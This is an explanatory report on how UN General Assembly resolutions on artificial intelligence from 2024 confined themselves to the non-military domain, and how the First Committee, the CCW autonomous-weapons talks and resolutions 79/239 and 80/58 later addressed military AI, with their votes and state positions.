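# How UN General Assembly resolutions on artificial intelligence left out military uses

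## Before 2024: how the UN divided AI from weapons

The United Nations deals with artificial intelligence (AI) in two separate sets of texts. Since 2024 its General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, has adopted broad agreements on AI that cover only the "non-military domain". Another series of resolutions, which states prepare in the Assembly's disarmament committee, covers "AI in the military domain", the UN's term for every military use of AI, from logistics and intelligence to targeting. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describe "a clear separation" within the UN between the two fields. The UN's wording for this separation dates from 2024, but the division itself is older and has to do with how the Assembly shares out its work and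 with ten years of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

### What an Assembly resolution can do

A General Assembly resolution is a formal, non-binding text in which member states make recommendations to governments or to other parts of the UN. Only the Security Council can adopt resolutions with legal force, according to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for students of its procedure. The Assembly therefore cannot forbid a state to build or use a weapon. It can, however, direct the UN's own work by asking the Secretary-General for a report, convening a meeting, placing a subject on next year's agenda or setting up a new body. Its resolutions may also slowly change what governments regard as normal conduct. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors these debates, argues in its overview *UN General Assembly First Committee* that resolutions can establish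 standards of behaviour and show where states are ready to negotiate a treaty. It also complains that delegations table much the same disarmament texts every year.

States adopt a resolution either by consensus or by a vote. Consensus means that nobody asks for a vote, so a single state can prevent it by requesting one. A state with reservations can let a text pass and explain them afterwards. The UN estimates that the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus. In a recorded vote, the minutes show how each country voted. A simple majority is normally enough, although the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* lists recommendations on peace and security among the "important issues" that need a two-thirds majority. Abstentions do not count towards the total for either kind of majority.

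Sponsors who want consensus have to bargain with every government that might object, and the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a companion guide, explains how delegations use the threat of objecting to extract concessions. If sponsors settle for a majority, they can keep their wording but lose the objectors' support. A government that wants all 193 members behind a text on AI therefore has a practical reason to leave out any subject over which a military power would call a vote.

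A draft resolution can reach the plenary, the meeting of the whole Assembly, by two routes. For some agenda items, the sponsor submits the text directly to the plenary, usually after negotiating it informally. Most items go first to one of six Main Committees, where every member state may take part and is represented by specialist diplomats. The committee debates the draft, acts on it and recommends it to the plenary, where states act on it again.

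Two of the Assembly's six main committees matter here. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security. The Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on "the problems raised by the discovery of atomic energy". According to the United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*, the First Committee recommended that resolution. The Second Committee handles economic growth and development. The United Nations' *Economic and Financial Committee (Second Committee)* lists information and communications technologies for development among the committee's subjects, along with debt, poverty and agriculture. Neither committee's remit mentions AI by name. A dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military applications, can therefore come before either committee, depending on which application a resolution's sponsors have in mind.

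Sponsors who send a text through the First Committee also have to expect a contested vote. In December 2023, the plenary adopted only 21 of the committee's 61 drafts, about a third, without a vote, according to a United Nations press release. The UN puts the share for all Assembly resolutions at four fifths.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments first approached military AI as a question about weapons, and they did so outside the Assembly. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial executions, reported to the Human Rights Council on lethal autonomous weapons. Later that year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject. The CCW, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties meet in Geneva, prohibits or restricts particular weapons deemed excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs'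 *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* records three years of informal expert meetings from 2014, followed from 2017 by sessions of a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties despite its name.

The group's subject is lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. This is a working description, because states have never agreed on a definition. The definition matters because it would determine which weapons a future agreement covers. As late as 2025, Bruun and colleagues report, India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only systems that identify, select and engage a target, because they feared that a broader definition would include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it and that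 adding "identify" could narrow the talks too far.

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so they cannot adopt a text that lacks it, whereas the General Assembly can put such a text to a vote. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes how this rule has affected talks on autonomous weapons. At the treaty's review conference in December 2021, most parties wanted a legally binding instrument, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed. The conference ended with a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". At a five-day meeting in Geneva the following March, Russia refused to accept the agenda, arguing that sanctions had kept its delegates from travelling there. The meeting spent two days on procedure and the other three on closed informal talks.

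In 2021, after 20 days of meetings, the group failed to agree on a substantive report. An earlier SIPRI account attributes much of this failure to Russia and "a handful of other delegations", particularly India and Cuba.

The talks led the parties to adopt 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the group converged on the view that states must not use such weapons if they cannot do so in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. In November 2023 the parties gave the group a three-year mandate to formulate, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument". They did not decide whether that instrument would be binding.

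Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, takes this record as proof that the CCW is no longer a useful forum. Russia disagrees. Its delegate told the First Committee in November 2023 that the group was "the only and best forum", since all the key states took part and it balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests, according to the UN General Assembly's (2023) verbatim record. *AI in the Military Domain*, a July 2026 analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, explains that many major military states want to keep the subject in the CCW because any one of them can prevent an outcome there. That power to block protects states that fear new limits, and it is why states that want a ban find the CCW defective.

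### Military AI that is not an autonomous weapon

Even a successful negotiation in Geneva would not cover most military uses of AI. The clearest example is the decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends actions, such as targets, to a human commander. Suppose such a system sifts drone footage and intercepted calls and lists twenty buildings as probable command posts. An officer approves one of them, and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb on it. AI has had a large influence on who dies, but no weapon selected its own target, so the strike did not involve an autonomous weapon. The law of war applies to the strike as it would to any other, but no forum has a mandate to consider how far the officer may rely on the list, how long they should spend checking it, or what testing the software needs.

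Military AI and autonomous weapons only partly overlap. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* notes that weapons can be autonomous without AI. Once armed, a mine acts on a trigger mechanism, and weapons with simple autonomous functions have existed for decades. AI, in turn, may only assist a human operator, for instance by pointing out objects in a camera's view without being able to respond to them. When the UN asked states in 2025 where they saw opportunities for military AI, their answers included intelligence and surveillance, cyber defence, logistics, training, and peacekeeping. Hardly any of these uses fall within the mandate of a group on lethal autonomous weapons.

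Despite its narrow focus, that group was the main place where governments discussed military AI for most of a decade, largely because no other forum had taken up the broader subject. SIPRI researchers called the CCW process the "focal point" of discussion between governments on military applications of AI and autonomy, and Bruun and colleagues date sustained attention to the wider field only from 2023.

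### The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons

In autumn 2023 a group of states led by Austria brought a draft resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists 27 original sponsors, including Germany, Mexico, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) gives a total of 43 sponsors by the time of the committee's vote on 1 November. The committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 22 December the plenary adopted it as resolution 78/241, which Human Rights Watch (2024) called the first Assembly resolution on "killer robots".

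The plenary vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, and 26 states did not vote. The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were among those that abstained. The United States and the United Kingdom voted in favour.

A large majority of states supported the resolution, but its requests were modest. In the UN General Assembly's final text, states stressed an "urgent need" to address the challenges of autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the group in Geneva. They asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report to the next session. They put the subject on that session's agenda but did not call for treaty negotiations. The preamble mentions concerns about "new technological applications in the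 military domain, including those related to artificial intelligence", a broader subject than weapons, but every request in the operative paragraphs concerns only autonomous weapons.

Explaining its opposition in the First Committee, Russia described the draft as an attempt to move the subject out of the CCW and rejected both a binding instrument and any moratorium. It also argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators and that the draft left out this benefit. Iran, which abstained, objected among other things that the draft did not define its central term and that it praised a conference whose organisers had excluded certain states.

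The United States voted yes, and its delegate expected the Secretary-General's report to help the Geneva group. The delegate also called the CCW "a uniquely appropriate forum" and said that Washington would not support a parallel process. Russia and the United States therefore both wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, although they voted on opposite sides. They disagreed about whether a report to the Assembly would already start to move it elsewhere. Austria's majority had won the right to discuss autonomous weapons in New York, but a fair part of that majority had agreed only on the understanding that discussions there would not replace those in Geneva.

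### The US Political Declaration

The most developed commitments on military uses of AI beyond weapons came from outside the UN. In February 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague, the first in the REAIM series on responsible military AI. The declaration is voluntary, creates no treaty obligations, provides for no inspections and prohibits no category of weapon. But its scope is far wider than that of the CCW talks. The US Defense Department's account, which Defense and Munitions reprinted, includes both weapons and decision-support systems among the military AI capabilities at issue.

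The declaration contains ten measures. The endorsing states hold that armed forces should:

- carry out legal reviews or take similar steps to keep their use of AI within international law;
- put senior officials in charge of overseeing applications with serious consequences;
- train personnel to understand a system's limits, so as to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
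- give each system an explicit, well-defined use and test it rigorously for that use throughout its life;
- use methods and data that their own defence staff can audit, and reduce unintended bias;
- keep the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to switch a system off.

The measures on training and auditing apply directly to the officer with the list of buildings, whom a rule on autonomous weapons would not cover. They are weak because they describe only what states "should" do, and each state judges its own compliance. But endorsers do promise to implement the measures, to publish "appropriate information" about how they do so, and to keep meeting.

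Support grew quickly at first. There were 47 endorsing states in November 2023, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, a Defense Department news article. By March 2024 there were 54, more than a quarter of the UN's membership, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary. That month the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

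The process depended heavily on the United States, which founded it. Just Security reports that it stopped with the change of US administration in 2025, and in July 2026 the journal still described the American effort as suspended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the process's training and assistance work in the past tense and suggests that the REAIM summits absorb some of it. Nobody has withdrawn the text, as far as the public record shows, but a voluntary arrangement is hard to sustain without a convenor.

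At the start of 2024, the declaration was still gaining signatures, and UN bodies had addressed the wider subject of military AI only occasionally. The Human Rights Council had adopted a resolution in October 2022 on the human rights implications of new military technologies, and the Security Council had held a meeting on AI in 2023 at Britain's initiative. The General Assembly first considered military AI in the session that opened in September 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. In January 2024 the Assembly had no resolution on AI in general, and its only one on military AI was resolution 78/241, which made requests about autonomous weapons.

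## March to September 2024: three agreements limited to non-military AI

Between March and September 2024, the General Assembly adopted three broad agreements on AI. The United States led the first and China the second, while Sweden and Zambia facilitated the negotiations on the third, the Global Digital Compact. Each contains an exclusion clause that confines it to the "non-military domain". The clauses differ in wording and position, and in the US-led text, the position makes it somewhat unclear how much the clause covers.

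### Resolution 78/265

The United States circulated a draft in December 2023. Its ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called the aim of winning all 193 member states' support "crazily ambitious", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). More than three months of talks followed. American diplomats considered thousands of edits and comments from 120 countries, a US official told reporters in FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*. The number of co-sponsors rose from just over 50 in mid-March to 97 on the eve of adoption. It reached 123, including China, on the day itself, according to Besheer's Voice of America report *At UN, Nations Cooperate Toward Safe, Trustworthy AI Systems* (2024). The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote on 21 March, according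 to the official record.

The resolution treats AI as a means to sustainable development. In it, states resolve to narrow the gap between countries with and without access to AI, encourage one another to develop regulation, and call for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, notes that the text sets goals and principles but creates no rules, starts no treaty negotiation and proposes no international body.

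In a General Assembly resolution, the preamble gives the Assembly's reasons, and the numbered operative paragraphs contain what it decides, asks or recommends. The exclusion clause of 78/265 is part of a definition in the sixth paragraph of the preamble. "For the purpose of this resolution", the expression "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" refers only to systems "in the non-military domain". Under the same definition, such systems must also be reliable, explainable and respectful of human rights, among other qualities. The preamble has no sentence excluding military AI from the resolution as a whole. Read strictly, the limit therefore applies only where the defined expression appears, and some parts of the resolution do not use it.

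The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in operative paragraphs 2 and 3 and in the opening words of paragraphs 4 and 6, the two long lists of recommended measures. Some items on those lists refer only to "artificial intelligence systems". Item 6(b) encourages testing before deployment, and 6(k) promotes transparency and human oversight for systems that "make or support decisions". Read alone, 6(k) would cover a system that proposes targets to an officer. But each item completes a sentence that begins by promoting safe, secure and trustworthy systems, so the better reading is that the phrase's civilian limit applies to the items too. Item 6(d), on public understanding of the "appropriate civil use" of AI, is one of the few places where the operative part states a civilian limit explicitly.

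Paragraph 5 of the UN General Assembly text is harder to read as limited to non-military AI, because it doesn't use the defined expression. In it, states call on one another to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Taken literally, this would cover an army's surveillance software as well as a welfare office's.

The plainer wording in paragraph 5 is little evidence that the drafters meant to include armies, because they could hardly have used the defined expression there. A trustworthy system respects human rights by definition, so a call to stop using trustworthy systems that violate them would make no sense. Moreover, the title and the stated purposes all concern development, and the sponsor told reporters that the resolution left military uses out. The journal note also treats the whole resolution as applying to the non-military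 domain.

The wording of the definition therefore does not limit every operative paragraph, although the context suggests that states understood the whole text to apply only to civilian AI. A campaigner could argue from the literal wording that paragraph 5 covers military systems, but would gain little, because the paragraph is only a recommendation and human rights law already binds the state concerned.

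### Resolution 78/311

China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), followed on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus with American support (Lederer, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, Associated Press, 2024). Capacity-building here means helping developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and funding to use AI. In the resolution, states encourage training, joint research and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". They also call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI and ask the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face. The draft went straight to the plenary under an agenda item on economic and social questions, so no Main Committee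 considered it.

The Chinese drafters also put their exclusion clause in the sixth paragraph of the preamble, and they reused much of the American list of qualities there. But they moved the military limit out of the definition and into a separate statement that the resolution deals with capacity-building "in the non-military domain" and "does not touch the development or use ...". Because this statement is about the resolution as a whole, the limit covers every operative paragraph, whatever term the paragraph uses for AI, and the doubt about paragraph 5 of the American text cannot arise.

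The clause does not keep civilian and military AI apart in practice, because AI is a dual-use technology. Suppose a ministry sends thirty engineers on a course that another government offers in response to the resolution, and two years later some of them write software for the army that picks out vehicles in drone footage. The course falls within the resolution and the later work falls outside it, although both use the same skills. States did not ask recipients to keep the assistance civilian and set up no means of checking, so the clause only defines what the resolution covers.

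### The Global Digital Compact

The third text has no national sponsor, so it has no count of co-sponsors. Sweden and Zambia, as co-facilitators, prepared the drafts for the member states. World leaders adopted the final text on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future (resolution 79/1), a wide-ranging declaration on international cooperation. They did so without a vote, after seven states led by Russia tried from the floor to add a sentence to the Pact on non-intervention in domestic affairs, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots* (2024).

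The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* covers internet access, the digital economy, online safety, data and, as the last of its five objectives, AI. Under that objective, states commit to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. The exclusion clause is in the fourth paragraph, where states set out the "objectives, principles, commitments and actions" that they undertake "in the non-military domain". This is the broadest of the three clauses because it applies to every kind of digital technology and comes before all the states' commitments.

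Negotiators added the phrase late. *The Global Digital Compact* (2024), a blog analysis of the second revision, gives the dates of the earlier drafts. Comparing the drafts shows where the phrase first appeared and how it moved, and that negotiators added and then removed a reference to international humanitarian law over the same weeks.

| Draft | Date in 2024 | Position of "non-military domain" | Humanitarian law named among the foundations |
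|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 1 April | Absent | No |
| First revision | 15 May | Absent | No |
| Second revision | 26 June | Three passages on cybersecurity, one on AI | Yes |
| Third revision | 11 July | Paragraph 4, for the whole text | No |
| Adopted text | 22 September | Paragraph 4, for the whole text | No |

Neither the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* nor the first revision, of May 2024, limits its statement of aims to the non-military domain. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* lists the references to that domain among the additions made in June.

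That second revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) of 26 June, used the phrase three times to limit cybersecurity standards and training to civilian work. In the AI chapter, the phrase described the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems that existing international efforts were promoting. It did not restrict the commitments that followed, so on a literal reading the proposed scientific panel could still have studied military AI.

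The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), issued fifteen days after the previous revision, replaces the four references to the non-military domain with a single one in paragraph 4 that limits the entire Compact. The co-facilitators also removed humanitarian law from the list of foundations, to which it had been added in June, and cut a warning about risks to "international peace and security" from a paragraph on information manipulation. The three edits are consistent with one another, since a purely civilian text has less need to mention the law of war or international security. But the drafts do not name the delegations that asked for them, and different governments may have asked for different changes. Between the two revisions, the Assembly adopted China's resolution, which has a non-military clause covering its whole text. That resolution may have served as a model, although only the timing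 suggests this.

The co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a draft stands unless a delegation objects before a deadline. A fourth revision followed in late August under a second silence procedure and left the clause unchanged.

The clause puzzled some people following the talks from outside. Kiki Fong Lim discussed it on a mailing list of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, in an exchange that Karakhanyan (2024) resumed in September. Lim wrote that the phrase had been useful where it limited training activities, but that at the head of the text it seemed to allow states to set aside their commitments in the military domain. Both participants asked what that domain includes, for instance whether it covers defence intelligence or the use of troops against civil unrest. None of the three agreements defines it, so each government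 can decide for itself what it covers.

### Military AI in the Pact for the Future

The Compact is an annex to the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which does address military AI, under Action 27 of its chapter on peace and security. In paragraph 48(b), states decide to "advance with urgency" the Geneva discussions on lethal autonomous weapons systems, with the aim of developing an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In paragraph 48(d), they decide to continue assessing the risks and possible opportunities of military applications of AI, in consultation with "relevant stakeholders".

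Paragraph 48(d) is broad enough to include logistics, intelligence and decision-support systems, which the Geneva talks leave out, but it is vague. States named no body to do the work on military AI, set no date and requested no dedicated report. For autonomous weapons, they named the group that should do the work, and in paragraph 48(e) they asked the Secretary-General to keep reporting on new technologies and international security. The word "continue" in paragraph 48(d) implies that an assessment was already under way, but in September 2024 the Assembly had no process of its own for one.

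Even the more specific commitment disappointed supporters of a treaty. Stop Killer Robots called the passage on autonomous weapons "significantly weaker than earlier drafts" and blamed resistance from a small minority that included Russia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also objected that the passage does not reflect the majority's wish for a legally binding instrument. This is an advocate's account, but it fits the positions Russia and the United States took on autonomous weapons in 2023.

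The leaders who limited the Compact to civilian technology also addressed military AI in the Pact, which is part of the same resolution. The exclusion clause therefore cannot mean that they thought military AI was outside the United Nations' remit. They covered it in the Pact's chapter on peace and security, in much less detail than civilian AI received in the Compact.

### Why the sponsors left military uses out

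According to FedScoop, a US official told reporters anonymously in March 2024 that the administration had made "a purposeful choice in pursuing a consensus-based UN resolution" to leave out military uses. The official added that civilian AI deserved separate attention and that defence was being discussed in "ample places", including within the UN system. Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) also cites an unnamed official on the decision to keep military uses "on a separate track". Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, did not mention the exclusion in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), where he said Washington had turned to the Assembly to have "a truly global conversation" on managing the technology.

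The stated reasons are therefore consensus, a civilian focus and the existence of other forums. Consensus explains the most. A text about development can simply not mention military uses, so an explicit exclusion is needed only if some governments want to be certain that nobody will later apply the text to their armed forces.

The voting record supports this inference, although no official cited it. Nine days after Axios reported on the American draft, India voted against resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons, while China, Israel and Türkiye abstained. All four later co-sponsored resolution 78/265. The United Nations' *Security Council Media Stakeout by Linda Thomas-Greenfield* (2024) already lists India, Israel and Türkiye as sponsors on 14 March. Russia, which had also voted against the earlier text, did not call a vote on this one. These governments could accept general principles for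 AI when the principles did not cover their weapons. It is less clear that they would have blocked a text without the clause, because nobody publicly proposed one.

The war in Gaza made military AI an even more sensitive subject. When a reporter asked Thomas-Greenfield whether it was fine for Israel to use AI there, she replied, "That's not for me to comment on", according to Democracy Now!'s *UNGA Considers AI Resolution as Rights Groups Condemn EU's AI Act*. Because the resolution left out military uses, its sponsors did not have to agree on an answer to that question.

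The other forum that mattered most to Washington was its own Political Declaration on military AI. According to the journal note, the United States had "drafted and proposed" that text alone and was seeking support for it at the time. The note does not call this a motive. It would be a plausible one, because American diplomats had to bargain over wording with 120 governments in the Assembly but could offer the declaration to other states as a finished document. However, officials spoke only of separate tracks and never said they wanted to protect the declaration from a UN negotiation.

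China's public explanation of its resolution covered the subject but not the clause excluding military uses. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN and a former head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told reporters on 1 July that Beijing had acted because the AI gap between the developed North and the developing South was widening. He described the American text as "more general" and China's as focused on capacity-building.

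Fu also told the reporters that the military dimension was very important, according to Lederer. The ambassador said the international community needed to reduce the dangers of AI development, and noted that China was taking part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Fu added that some countries were thinking of proposing an Assembly resolution on military AI that same year, "and we are in broad support of that initiative". China, which had sponsored the most explicit exclusion clause, was therefore expecting a separate military text on the day the clause was adopted, and said it welcomed one. No draft was public yet, so the remark did not commit China to any particular wording.

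The Compact is the least documented case. Its drafts show when the clause was added but not why. The obvious explanation is again consensus, because the co-facilitators needed a text that no delegation would object to, but this is a guess.

### What the exclusion clause does not change

An exclusion clause limits what a text covers. When states write that a resolution "does not touch" military AI, they neither approve of military AI nor condemn it, so a government cannot cite the resolution as authority for a weapon or a targeting system.

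The UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply to military uses of AI just as they did before March 2024. The clause does not suspend any law, and Assembly resolutions of this kind could not release a state from a treaty because they are recommendations. Although humanitarian law was removed from the Compact's list of foundations, leaders recognised in the Pact itself that it "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", and they undertook to respect the law on means and methods of warfare.

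The clause excludes military AI from the additional guidance that states agreed for civilian systems. States encouraged testing before deployment and a right of redress for people harmed by automated decisions in resolution 78/265, and promised "robust human oversight" in the Compact. An officer who approves a strike from a list compiled by software must still obey the law of war, but these commitments were not meant to cover that software. Comparable guidance for military AI would have to come from another text. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024.

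## December 2024 to 2026: how the First Committee took up military AI

Resolution 79/239 came from the Netherlands and South Korea, the hosts of the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In October 2024, a month after the second summit, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, told the First Committee that it was time to bring the discussion to the UN (Kingdom of the Netherlands, *UNGA 1C*).

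### Why the sponsors chose the First Committee

The REAIM summits bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society outside the UN. They took place in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026), an article from a Geneva security policy centre. About 2,000 people attended the Seoul summit, in den Bosch said, and 61 countries, less than a third of the UN's membership, endorsed its outcome document.

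Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, where only 35 states signed the recommendations. That was fewer than half of the states present, which Ermert (2026) puts at 80 in the news report *Artificial Intelligence* and other counts put at 85. The text was not especially demanding. *Pathways to Action*, the outcome document (REAIM, 2026), opens with the signatories' agreement that military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security", and it lists the technology's benefits before its risks. The low count cannot explain why the sponsors had gone to the UN sixteen months earlier, but it shows that they could not have relied on the summits to reach more states each time.

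Every member state has a seat in the First Committee, whether or not it attended a summit on military AI. Military AI also fits the committee's remit, and the 2024 resolutions on civilian AI did not cover it. The CCW was a poor alternative because its subject is narrow and it decides by consensus. The First Committee can decide by majority, as it did in 2023 when it adopted Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons.

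Russia and Belarus later argued for using the UN Disarmament Commission instead, a deliberative body that already had emerging technologies on its agenda. It is also open to all member states, so universal membership alone did not decide the choice of venue. A First Committee resolution had the further advantage of letting its sponsors commission a report and then return each autumn with a new request.

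In den Bosch was chairing the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, so he had little reason to weaken them. In the same speech he invited states outside the CCW to follow those talks as observers. The Netherlands and South Korea had consulted a group of fifteen states from different regions on their draft, which they meant to cover the rest of military AI.

### Resolution 79/239

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2024. The third paragraph of its preamble reverses the exclusion clauses in the civilian texts. In it, states note that the resolution concerns AI "applied in the military domain" at every stage from pre-design to decommissioning, and that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Like the civilian texts, the resolution does not define either domain.

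States also limited the resolution's scope by asking the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". They called for the new discussions to complement the CCW talks in Geneva. In 2023 the United States had said it would not support a process parallel to the CCW, so this limit probably made the text easier for it to accept, although American officials did not give that as their reason.

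Everything from logistics to targeting software falls between these two boundaries. The preamble mentions "systems that support military operations" alongside weapons, so an Assembly resolution now clearly covers a program that lists buildings for an officer to approve. The resolution gives the officer little guidance. States recognise a need for safeguards, including measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force", but do not specify how thoroughly a commander must check a machine's recommendation.

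In the first operative paragraph, states affirm that international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. The quoted words let states agree that the law applies without agreeing on which conduct each branch governs. The dispute over human rights law a year later showed how much they had left unresolved.

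In most of the remaining paragraphs, states encourage exchanges of good practice, voluntary help for developing countries, and meetings on "responsible application", which they describe as including AI that is human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy. The firm decisions were to commission the report and to put military AI on the following year's agenda. States adopted the resolution by a large majority, with the United States voting in favour, Russia against and Belarus abstaining.

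### The Secretary-General's report of 2025

The Secretary-General's report, A/80/78, appeared in June 2025. Bruun and colleagues call it the first by a Secretary-General on AI in the military domain. It is mainly a survey of opinion, because the resolution asked the Secretary-General to summarise the views that governments sent in and to catalogue "existing and emerging normative proposals", meaning rules and standards already adopted or suggested.

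The annex to the United Nations report also contains submissions from contributors other than governments, including the Red Cross, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the research project Autonorms and the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body linked to the REAIM summits. Russia also took part, although it had voted against the resolution that commissioned the report. Its delegate later told the First Committee that Russia had made "a substantial contribution" setting out its position in detail.

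The sponsors then proposed that states meet for three days in Geneva in 2026 to discuss the report's observations and conclusions.

### Resolution 80/58 and the American reversal

When the Netherlands presented the second draft on 6 November 2025, its delegate described a "gradual step by step approach" without "a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record. The draft had 63 co-sponsors. The secretariat estimated the Geneva meeting would cost about $78,000, mostly for conference services.

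States voted separately on 14 paragraphs and kept them all. The paragraph on international law drew 12 abstentions. The most votes against any paragraph, 4, went to the one that set the length of the meeting and opened it to civil society and industry. The committee then approved the whole draft with 5 votes against and 5 abstentions. The transcript records 163 votes in favour, while *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports 166.

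The plenary adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, according to the UN's meeting page, although some accounts give 5 December. It adopted two other resolutions on military AI at the same meeting. The table shows all three votes, taken from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
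|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 | The same five, with Argentina, Central African Republic, France, United Kingdom |
| Lethal autonomous weapons systems | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same five as on 80/58, with Belarus |

In 2025 the United States reversed its position on both subjects, having voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023 and the military AI resolution in 2024. Its delegate told the committee that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate argued that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegate also objected to the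 paragraphs naming human rights law.

The change had more to do with American policy than with the wording. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, whose first operative paragraph already named human rights law. The main addition in 2025 was a three-day meeting that would produce a factual summary, and the plan gave the UN no control over anyone's software. The American argument was about what such meetings might lead to. The Dutch assurance could be read either way on this point, because a process without a fixed endpoint commits nobody to a treaty but does not rule one out.

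The delegate added that the United States welcomed engagement outside the UN with other countries and had set the standard for military AI with its own policies. But the Political Declaration, the main US channel for such engagement, had stopped operating by then.

Russia objected in more detail. Its delegate argued that the sponsors were promoting an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use, with criteria such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" that are absent from humanitarian law. The delegate also complained that the draft exaggerated the risks of AI, ignored its capacity to reduce errors and endorsed REAIM, which Russia regards as a non-inclusive format. Russia also opposed the draft's references to human rights law and the role it gave non-governmental organisations.

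Russia said that the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. It warned that the Geneva meeting might repeat the experience of the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where, it said, a limited number of states restated familiar positions. The cost argument is weak because the sum was small. The complaint about REAIM is stronger, because the sponsors did use the summits' vocabulary. HCSS, a Dutch think tank that runs the secretariat of the REAIM-linked Global Commission, described the resolution as a possible step towards making norms in this field more permanent.

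Some supporters shared Russia's unease about the vocabulary, but for different reasons. Mexico voted in favour, but its delegate objected to the repeated use of "responsible" before member states had agreed on its meaning. The delegate also feared that countries already using military AI would set standards for those that were not, and criticised resistance to clear language on human control. Egypt, which had helped prepare the draft, also wanted stronger language on human control and argued that the text should not treat opportunities as equal to risks. India voted for the resolution but refused to accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict.

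Iran abstained on more basic grounds. Its delegate said it was premature to claim that international law applies fully to AI, and asked for a comprehensive study first. Belarus also abstained, objecting that the draft did not define its key concepts. The 167 votes therefore show broad agreement that the UN should discuss military AI, but much less agreement on what rules should result.

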